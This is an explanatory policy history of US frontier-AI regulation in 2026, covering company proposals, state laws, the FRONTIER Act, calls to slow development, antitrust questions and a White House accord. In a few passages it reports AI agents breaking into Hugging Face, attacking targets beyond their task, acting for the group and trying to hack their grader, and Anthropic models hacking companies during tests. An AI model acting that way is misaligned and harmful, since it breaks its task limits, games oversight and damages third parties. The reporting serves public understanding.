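The companies also had a commercial reason to want a formal procedure, because the government had begun to intervene without one. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models and lifted them after talks with the company. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to approved partners for about two weeks while officials tested them, though a White House official said OpenAI had not needed permission to release them. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary testing, but companies planning a release under it could not be sure what officials would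 ask for or how long they would take.

### The two proposals of June

OpenAI (2026) published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* on 2 June, and Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days later. The table compares the duties each company wanted Congress to impose.

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁵ operations, from developers with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | The most capable models, with no figures |
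| Developers' own tests | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research | Similar risks, plus chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Outside checks | An independent evaluator publishes its own view of the risks | A federal centre tests models before public release, auditors check compliance every year, and certified assessors make periodic technical reviews |
| Public documents | A safety framework, a report on each major new model and an overall risk report every six months | A safety framework and transparency reports |
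| Incidents | Report to the government within 15 days | Report, with no stated deadline |
| Control over releases | Several options for blocking or reversing them | The federal centre gives advice and the developer decides |
| State laws | Congress overrides them only if the federal law is at least as strong, and only on the same functions | Congress overrides them on frontier safety once the federal framework is in place |
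| Lawsuits | Compliance gives no immunity | No blanket immunity for severe harms |

Both companies had changed their positions considerably. OpenAI had proposed a voluntary plan in 2025, but it now wanted compulsory duties and treated the state laws as a model for Congress. In 2024, Anthropic had argued against most enforcement before harm occurred, but its new framework allowed for fines on companies that released models with inadequate safeguards. The framework also protected contractors who reported problems, and Anthropic no longer accepted a federal disclosure law as a replacement for state rules.

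Anthropic's proposed computing threshold matched Europe's and was a tenth of California's. The proposal's alternative test, based on research spending, would cover well-funded developers with little revenue, whom California's SB 53 exempts from most of its duties. The proposal would also require companies to report any theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt.

To block a model under Anthropic's plan, a government agency would first review the developer's reports and the independent evaluation. It could act on four grounds:

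- The developer had not completed and published the required documents.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek a fine, a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic suggested that the agency might have to go to court, as a safeguard against abuse, with temporary orders available for imminent dangers. Another suggested safeguard would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of the risk.

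That last safeguard would protect developers from political favouritism, but if a qualified evaluator with full access wrongly found a model safe, and the developer agreed, the agency could do nothing. Anthropic recognised that companies might look for lenient evaluators, and proposed that officials rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

Amodei compared his proposal to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration, but the proposal is less strict than that comparison suggests. The FAA must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers, while Anthropic's framework does not require an evaluator to finish before each release. Anthropic also recommends testing and disclosure outright but lists the methods of blocking a model only as "possible approaches", and says lawmakers could start with a lighter version. Amodei thought much stricter rules might become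 necessary if the most powerful AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

### The gaps in OpenAI's plan

OpenAI proposed giving the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) notes that Trump's order had instead put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating the risks. CAISI would test the most capable models before their public release and recommend changes. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but could release the model against CAISI's advice. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

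The most detailed criticism came from Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. Khan argues that the duties the plan appears to list are really a sequence, and that the most important ones depend on things that do not exist. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and no pool of certified assessors. Congress could override state laws quickly, but building the federal system would take years, so overriding state laws first would leave the country with neither those laws nor a federal system.

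OpenAI anticipated part of this. It wanted compulsory testing to begin only once CAISI had enough expertise, and pre-emption of state laws to come when the full framework was "in place". But it gave no criteria for deciding when the framework was ready, so Congress could override state laws on the day it passed the statute.

Khan also objects that OpenAI left terms such as "severe risk" undefined, although the duties to test models and protect whistleblowers depend on them. She cites a 2022 law that requires companies to report serious cyberattacks. Four years later, the government still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop its measurements with the developers. Khan warns that whoever defines the measure of recursive self-improvement decides what counts as dangerous, so companies could shape the law's effect after Congress passed it.

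Khan's objection to the deadline is the most serious. CAISI would be most likely to miss it when many powerful models arrived at once, which is when the public would most need the tests. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension instead. OpenAI wanted the deadline so that a slow office would not hold up useful products, and an extension with a fixed end would largely meet that concern. Khan also thinks government staff could do the assessments, since there are only about five frontier developers.

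### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois passed the third state law on frontier AI, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July. It resembles the laws in California and New York but adds a requirement for outside audits, which Californian lawmakers had removed from SB 53. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

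Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic was the first major developer to endorse SB 315. OpenAI had listed the bill as one of its models for federal legislation on 2 June, before Pritzker signed it. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praised Illinois for adding independent verification and called OpenAI's strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws until they amount to a national standard that Congress can adopt.

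The two companies could support the same bill because it suited each company's strategy. Lehane wanted other states to copy the three existing laws, and warned against "policy creep" and against states conducting technical reviews of models. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state government relations, told Politico that the company wanted laws that "meaningfully" raised safety standards. If states follow OpenAI's approach, developers can comply with all of their laws at little extra cost, but no state is likely to try anything stricter. Anthropic's approach lets later laws correct the weaknesses of earlier ones, but makes the rules differ more between states.

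### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Its rules for frontier developers covered disclosure, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would also have restricted state laws for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could override the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

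After criticism of the pre-emption clause, Obernolte and Trahan turned the frontier rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors. Two days earlier, OpenAI had admitted that its models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. One co-sponsor, Erin Houchin of Indiana, cited the break-in as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

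The bill has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the one below. The financial thresholds cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, undergo an annual audit, and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
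| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organisation to assess its precautions continuously |

A new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing the verification organisations. The minimum requirements would fix the main weakness of SB 53, which lets each company write the rules it has to follow. The bill's fines would grow with each day of a violation, unlike SB 53's. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives a maximum of $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that went a year without the required audit could owe $365 million.

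The verification organisations would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass despite considerable danger. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives these organisations a reason to be strict, because they could lose their licences if they failed to identify inadequate protections in models they verified. The under secretary could raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them, so the government would need Congress to lower them as algorithms became more efficient.

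The bill's strongest provision is an emergency power. If a verification organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts up to 90 days and requires a written finding, and each renewal requires a new finding. The developer can demand a rapid hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

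Unlike Anthropic's June plan, the bill included a remedy that could stop a training run. But Anthropic's plan covered any significant risk of catastrophe, while the bill's emergency power requires an imminent one. The bill defines "imminent" loosely, as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. A secretary could argue that almost any dangerous model already presents such a risk, a developer could argue that disaster must be close, and the courts would have to decide.

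The bill would stop states from imposing new disclosure, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office said the clause was aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois, so it evidently hoped to displace existing laws too. ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, responded with *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

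OpenAI and Anthropic had said what they wanted from a federal law before the bill appeared. On 15 July Lehane called the June draft "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions were worthy of support. TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, called it a constructive starting point. However, the emergency power gave the government control over releases, which OpenAI had not wanted CAISI to have. Anthropic had said that Congress should override state laws only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. The FRONTIER Act probably does not meet that standard, because its computing threshold is higher and its grounds for blocking a model are narrower.

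The bill went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no further action. Obernolte had more success with a narrower bill to make CAISI permanent in law, which the House science committee approved in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to the headline of Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

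### The employees' letter

On 28 July, employees of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which had more than 1,100 early signatures, according to Lau and colleagues. The signatories wanted the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not call for a pause. Two days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

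A power to block individual models is poorly suited to the danger the letter concerned. An agency that judges models one at a time might find each one acceptable while AI research as a whole moved too fast for anyone to supervise. Limiting that speed requires a way to measure it. In its June blueprint, OpenAI had asked CAISI to develop such measurements urgently but proposed no limit on the pace.

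The signatories left open what the limit should be, who would decide to use it and how governments would verify it abroad. This made the statement easier to sign for people whose employers disagreed about blocking models. The statement conflicted with the Trump administration's policy of speeding up AI development to stay ahead of China.

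## September 2026: the call for a shared slowdown and the antitrust question

On 12 September 2026, about six weeks after the employees' letter, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asking the whole industry to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind agreed with him within hours. But competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking American antitrust law, and the companies were soon arguing with officials over whether they could cooperate at all.

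Alarm had been growing since July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a week of headlines before the essay, including ones about an earlier attack by a swarm of OpenAI agents and an Anthropic report on misuse of its models. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, also resigned that week. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports his warning that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the risk above 10 per cent within ten years.

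Congress was also paying attention, with the midterm elections less than two months away. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the companies' only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

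### Amodei's three steps

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of that time. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 researchers had plenty to study, including how OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He believed that an extra year or two of safety research before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

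His plan had three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would admit outside assessors to check that it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the other companies.
2. Coordination among democracies. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said that some of this was legally difficult and would need government support.
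3. Global coordination. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes the international agreements he had in mind. He thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He likened the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. But satellites could count missile silos, whereas the speed of AI research shows up mainly in a developer's internal records. An agreement with China would therefore need something like evaluators embedded in Chinese laboratories, which would be very hard to negotiate.

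Amodei accepted that the American lead over China limits how much democracies can slow down by themselves. If they slow by more than that lead, he wrote, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". Suppose American developers are six months ahead, and both sides would otherwise advance at the same speed. The Americans can then delay their own progress by a total of six months before China catches up, however gradually they slow down. If they slow to half speed, China catches up after 12 months, during which the Americans have made six months' progress. If they slow to three-quarters speed, China catches up after 24 months, during which they have made 18 months' progress.

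The total delay therefore cannot exceed the Americans' lead, however gradually they slow down. Unless that lead is a year or two, the extra time Amodei wanted depends on Chinese cooperation or on export controls that also slow Chinese developers.

### Agreement within nine hours

Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of the industry's recent calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". At 12.30 p.m. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis said at 7 p.m. that the details needed work but the direction was correct. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was among the executives who objected to the plan.

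These posts did not commit anyone to a particular speed. Altman went a little further by promising that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. He said he would welcome a "federal framework" of safety standards for advanced AI, in line with the mandatory national rules OpenAI had proposed in June, but that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. In an interview released the same day as Amodei's essay, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

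David Sacks replied that night by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without the government. If they refused, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". But a refusal to slow down alone would not prove that, because in a prisoner's dilemma, a company that wants everyone to slow down still has reason not to do so alone. If the companies slowed down together without the government, that would raise an antitrust question.

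### Why a pact to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains trade a little, so courts forbid only unreasonable restraints. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains the two ways courts decide which restraints are unreasonable.

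Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, meaning that the companies cannot defend them by showing a good purpose. Price-fixing is one kind, and an agreement to limit output is another, because buyers usually pay more when competitors jointly supply less. If the leading AI developers agreed not to build or release better models for three months, a court could well treat this as an agreement to limit output.

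Safety might not be an adequate defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so an industry could not defend itself by claiming that competition was too dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought the product, although a badly designed bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer.

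The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the slowdown. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a safety test pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models. The scheme could take three forms:

- Each developer decides for itself whether to pause. This carries little risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements.
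- Each developer signs a contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and orders the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct pact, but one company's failed test still holds back its rivals' products.
- The developers sign a pact with each other. This carries the greatest risk.

A pact works best with firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, but these also make it easier for a plaintiff to prove that an agreement exists.

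Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust suit can recover three times what they lost. If a court found that a pact had made a subscription worth $2 a month less to each of 20 million customers for six months, the loss would be $240 million and the companies would owe $720 million. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government approves of the pact.

### Why asking for a law is legal

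Competitors may, however, campaign together for a law that would slow them all down. The Supreme Court established this principle, known as the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, in two cases from the 1960s.

The first involved the rivalry between railways and trucks that Stigler later studied. A group of railways had run a publicity campaign against truckers and helped persuade Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill that would have allowed heavier loads. The truckers sued. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Court held that the Sherman Act does not prohibit competitors from jointly seeking government action, even if they intend to hurt a rival. The Court reasoned that prohibiting this would interfere with people's right to petition the government and deprive officials of information.

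*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the same principle to large coal companies and a union. Their opponents accused them of lobbying for a high minimum wage at mines that sold coal to a federal agency, in order to drive out small producers. Salop and Scheffman later called this strategy "raising rivals' costs". The doctrine protects such lobbying as fully as lobbying for the public good, so the legality of a campaign is no evidence about its motive.

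The protection does not cover a sham, such as a baseless lawsuit filed only to burden a competitor, nor does it cover every private rule that a government might later adopt. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring had helped pack a private association's meeting with people who would vote to keep plastic pipes out of its safety code. Many states and cities routinely wrote that code into law, but the Court still denied the company protection. AI developers that limit their own pace of development through an industry body could therefore face a lawsuit, even if they hoped Congress would adopt the same limit.

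If Congress imposed the limit, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because, as Felstead noted, a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its competitors. Four developers could lawfully ask Congress for a 90-day limit and then obey it, but they would risk enormous damages if they agreed on the same 90 days in private. A company that sincerely wants a shared slowdown therefore has a legal as well as a strategic reason to prefer a mandate. Amodei asked for a legal limit on pace in his second essay, in November. Felstead considered an act of Congress the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

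### The argument over a waiver

An antitrust waiver would allow companies to cooperate without requiring them to. Anthropic had earlier asked regulators only for guidance on what the law permits, but in September Amodei said that some conversations about safety would need a narrow waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The narrow waiver would let companies warn each other about a dangerous training method, while the broad exemption would let them limit output together, as a cartel does.

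The idea already had some support in the Senate. In *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) reports that at one point earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so the exemption would not have needed a separate law.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, objected on 15 September. He said he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes him as saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption. He thought the regulations would protect the leading companies by making it harder for challengers to enter the market. The subtitle of *How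 to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

Ferguson's suspicion makes economic sense. A waiver could allow the leading AI companies to restrict output, while expensive regulations kept newcomers from filling the gap, as in Buchanan and Tullock's account of pollution quotas. But the risk depends on how the waiver and the regulations are written. A duty to admit evaluators would do little to keep out small firms if it applied only to frontier developers. Congress could also limit a waiver to agreements that a regulator had approved and published. Felstead supports a narrow mechanism with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion, and opposes a general exemption for AI companies.

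The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether safety cooperation needed special protection, and most of them also opposed a formal exemption. The most common answer was that existing law could handle such cooperation but that guidance from the agencies would help. One expert warned that industries had long used safety as a pretext for standards that suppress competition. Another argued that developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public, and that the government should regulate them in advance rather than exempt them. At least one was open to an exemption, and thought that explicit coordination without an exemption or guidance would be a slippery slope.

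The Justice Department can give guidance through a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, and the FTC can give an advisory opinion. By June 2026 the two agencies had also opened a joint inquiry into new guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and several respondents asked them to protect work on AI safety. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that policymakers already have the tools they need.

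Guidance would probably be enough for companies that want to share test results or warn each other of security flaws, since courts would be unlikely to treat this as a limit on output. It offers much less protection for an agreement to limit the pace of development, because a letter from the Justice Department does not stop customers or states from suing. A waiver could block those suits and let companies sign a contract with penalties for cheating, but it would not require anyone to slow down, and a developer that refused to sign could continue at full speed.

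### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The first lawsuit came on 18 September, six days after the essay, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California on behalf of themselves and other customers. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages, a court order against the alleged agreement and a jury trial. According to the headline of the Associated Press's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the slowdown reduced the value of their subscriptions.

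The plaintiffs say that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They cite no leaked emails or secret meetings. They also cite the companies' public statements as evidence that the companies knew the antitrust risk and went ahead anyway. Amodei had written that some coordination would need a waiver, and Altman said two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one. The next day Chris Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

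The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' fears about safety are fake, and under the *Professional Engineers* decision they may not need to. They also told the court that they do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or a federal agency for regulation, so their case does not challenge conduct that the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects.

The plaintiffs' weakest point is proving an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour by competitors. Executives who all say that AI should slow down share an opinion, but they have not necessarily agreed to limit what they will sell. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it confirms that the companies were working together, although they might have been discussing security or testing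 rather than speed. The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something, and by 18 September none of the four companies had announced a shared limit on pace.

The case was still at this opening stage when Stan described it on 20 September, and no court had ruled on whether the public statements amounted to an agreement. But it had already shown the flaw in Sacks's dare. Within days of OpenAI saying it would act without waiting for the government, four of its customers cited that statement in court.

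### The White House accord

ABC News listed competition, the profit motive and "pushback from President Donald Trump" among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. On 29 September Trump instead signed a voluntary accord with the industry. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signatories as Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

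Their report and the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describe four layers of protection inside each company:

1. The company sets up "robust internal controls" on its frontier models.
2. Its own staff monitor whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor checks them too.
4. A committee of the company's board reviews the reports from both.

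The accord does not limit how fast a company may improve its models, so Zuckerberg could sign it without accepting the slowdown he had opposed. It also gives outsiders a smaller role than Amodei wanted. An auditor who checks whether a company's controls work may say little about whether they are strict enough, whereas an embedded evaluator would watch the training and report what went wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit such evaluators, so the accord added little for them.

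Trump said that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. He also said that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But neither the committee nor a rival could fine a company for breaking the accord. The FTC can sometimes punish a business that misleads consumers about its practices, so a company that advertised its compliance and then ignored the accord might face some legal risk, though one that simply withdrew would face very little.

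The president's signature would not have protected a pact to slow down either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of fixing prices argued that federal officials had known of their scheme and approved it. The Supreme Court held that officials' approval gave no immunity unless Congress had authorised it. The accord avoided this problem by asking each company to supervise itself rather than restrict its output in step with the others.

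At the same meeting, Trump backed the rapid construction of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws", which leaves room for later regulation. Amodei told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

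## October to December 2026: a draft bill and new requests for limits

The White House accord left open whether its steps should become law. Anthropic had meanwhile written its own bill and was showing it confidentially to a few congressional offices. Politico published the text on 16 October 2026. The bill would have given the government less power over a dangerous model than the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill introduced in July. On 30 November Amodei asked for a much stricter law, within hours of new proposals from the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

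### What the draft bill would do

Anthropic confirmed on the day of the leak that it was circulating the draft, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The government could block a model's release or use only if the danger met three conditions, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*:

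1. Size. The model threatened to cause more than $1 billion in damage, or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.
2. Cause. The harm would come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.
3. Timing. The risk was both foreseeable and imminent.

The figures come from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the dangers that a developer must plan for and disclose, and requires only that the danger be foreseeable. The draft instead used them to limit what the government could stop, and also required that the danger be imminent.

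Independent evaluators would check the developers' models and practices. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal court to block the model. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) writes that this would be hard for the department, which would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

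Evaluators would register with the department, but they would not need a licence or have to meet any official standard. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, so it could still hire an evaluator known for favourable reports. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. Anthropic had recognised this danger in its June framework.

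The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, including the main duties in California, New York and Illinois. It would not affect child-safety and civil-rights laws.

| Subject | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | The secretary of commerce, whose order the developer can challenge afterwards |
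| Grounds | An imminent risk above the size limits, from a listed cause | An imminent catastrophic risk, loosely defined as "present or impending" |
| Evaluators | Register themselves | Need a licence and can lose it |
| Standards | Only Congress can add them | The Commerce Department sets minimum requirements for safety frameworks |
| State laws | Overrides disclosure, evaluation and incident rules, and stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Overrides disclosure, audit and incident rules |

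The two bills differ most in how they handle an emergency. Both give the evaluator 72 hours to report. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days while the developer contested the order. Under Anthropic's draft, the model could stay in use until the department persuaded a judge to halt it.

### The dispute over the blocking power

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He noted that it required the court to consider the harm from blocking a model, but not the harm from leaving it in use. Courts normally weigh both when deciding on emergency orders. The draft also stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it would probably make such an order harder to get than under existing law.

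The requirement that a danger be imminent is a particular problem for biological weapons. Suppose a model raises the chance of an engineered epidemic in the coming year by one percentage point, and such an epidemic would kill a million people. The model would add 10,000 expected deaths, far above the draft's limit of 50. But nobody can say who will misuse the model or when, so a judge could reasonably find that no disaster is imminent.

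Hashim also objected that the draft was inflexible. Under it, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model, and the states could not fill the gap. Any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. Yet Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had recently said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive the following year.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse, but that the standard of proof should not be so high that nobody ever uses it. He compared the draft to the rules for urgent workplace dangers, which let a court act quickly.

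Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse, because the Commerce Department had temporarily placed export controls on two of the company's models that summer. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, accepted that officials might misuse such a power or threaten to. But he thought the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it later, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. He added that, under the workplace law Cimino had in mind, the government can obtain a temporary order without notifying the employer.

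The fear of abuse justifies a role for the courts, but not everything in the draft. The FRONTIER Act also lets a developer go to court after a short suspension. The draft's additional hurdles would protect a developer from a justified order as much as from an abusive one. They might not have helped Anthropic in the summer, since Cimino said the bill would leave the government's export controls and national security powers in place.

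The draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways. Hashim praised its provisions on security at AI companies and its treatment of models that escape containment or automate AI research. These dangers can arise before a company releases anything, so a law that focused on public releases would not cover them.

Cimino called the wording of the clause on state laws "not precise enough". He promised to revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. He was also open to stricter risk thresholds, but he offered only to keep discussing the court's role. He said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not also restrain regulation. The draft omitted limits on pace, he said, because Anthropic was still working out whether and how to put Amodei's September ideas into law.

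Mowshowitz thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic was still offering this compromise as a starting point in September, even though a company may have to compromise to get a bill passed. He argued that incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face had by then strengthened the case for stricter rules. Legislators also tend to treat a company's own text as the most it could want and bargain down from there. Anthropic's draft was already weaker than a bill that two members of Congress had introduced without the company's help.

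### Amodei's outline of 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies needed to slow down enough to get through its most dangerous stretch safely. He proposed a law based on five principles, most of which Lifland quotes at length:

1. Risk assessments. A company would assess a new frontier model each time it began to train the model or use it internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents to the public.
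2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or outside organisations they had licensed, would test every frontier model.
3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to admit them, so that they could judge whether its precautions were adequate and worked as described.
4. A speed limit. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
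5. Pacing the frontier. The law would hold back a model that reached a given level of capability until its developer had made matching improvements in safety and security.

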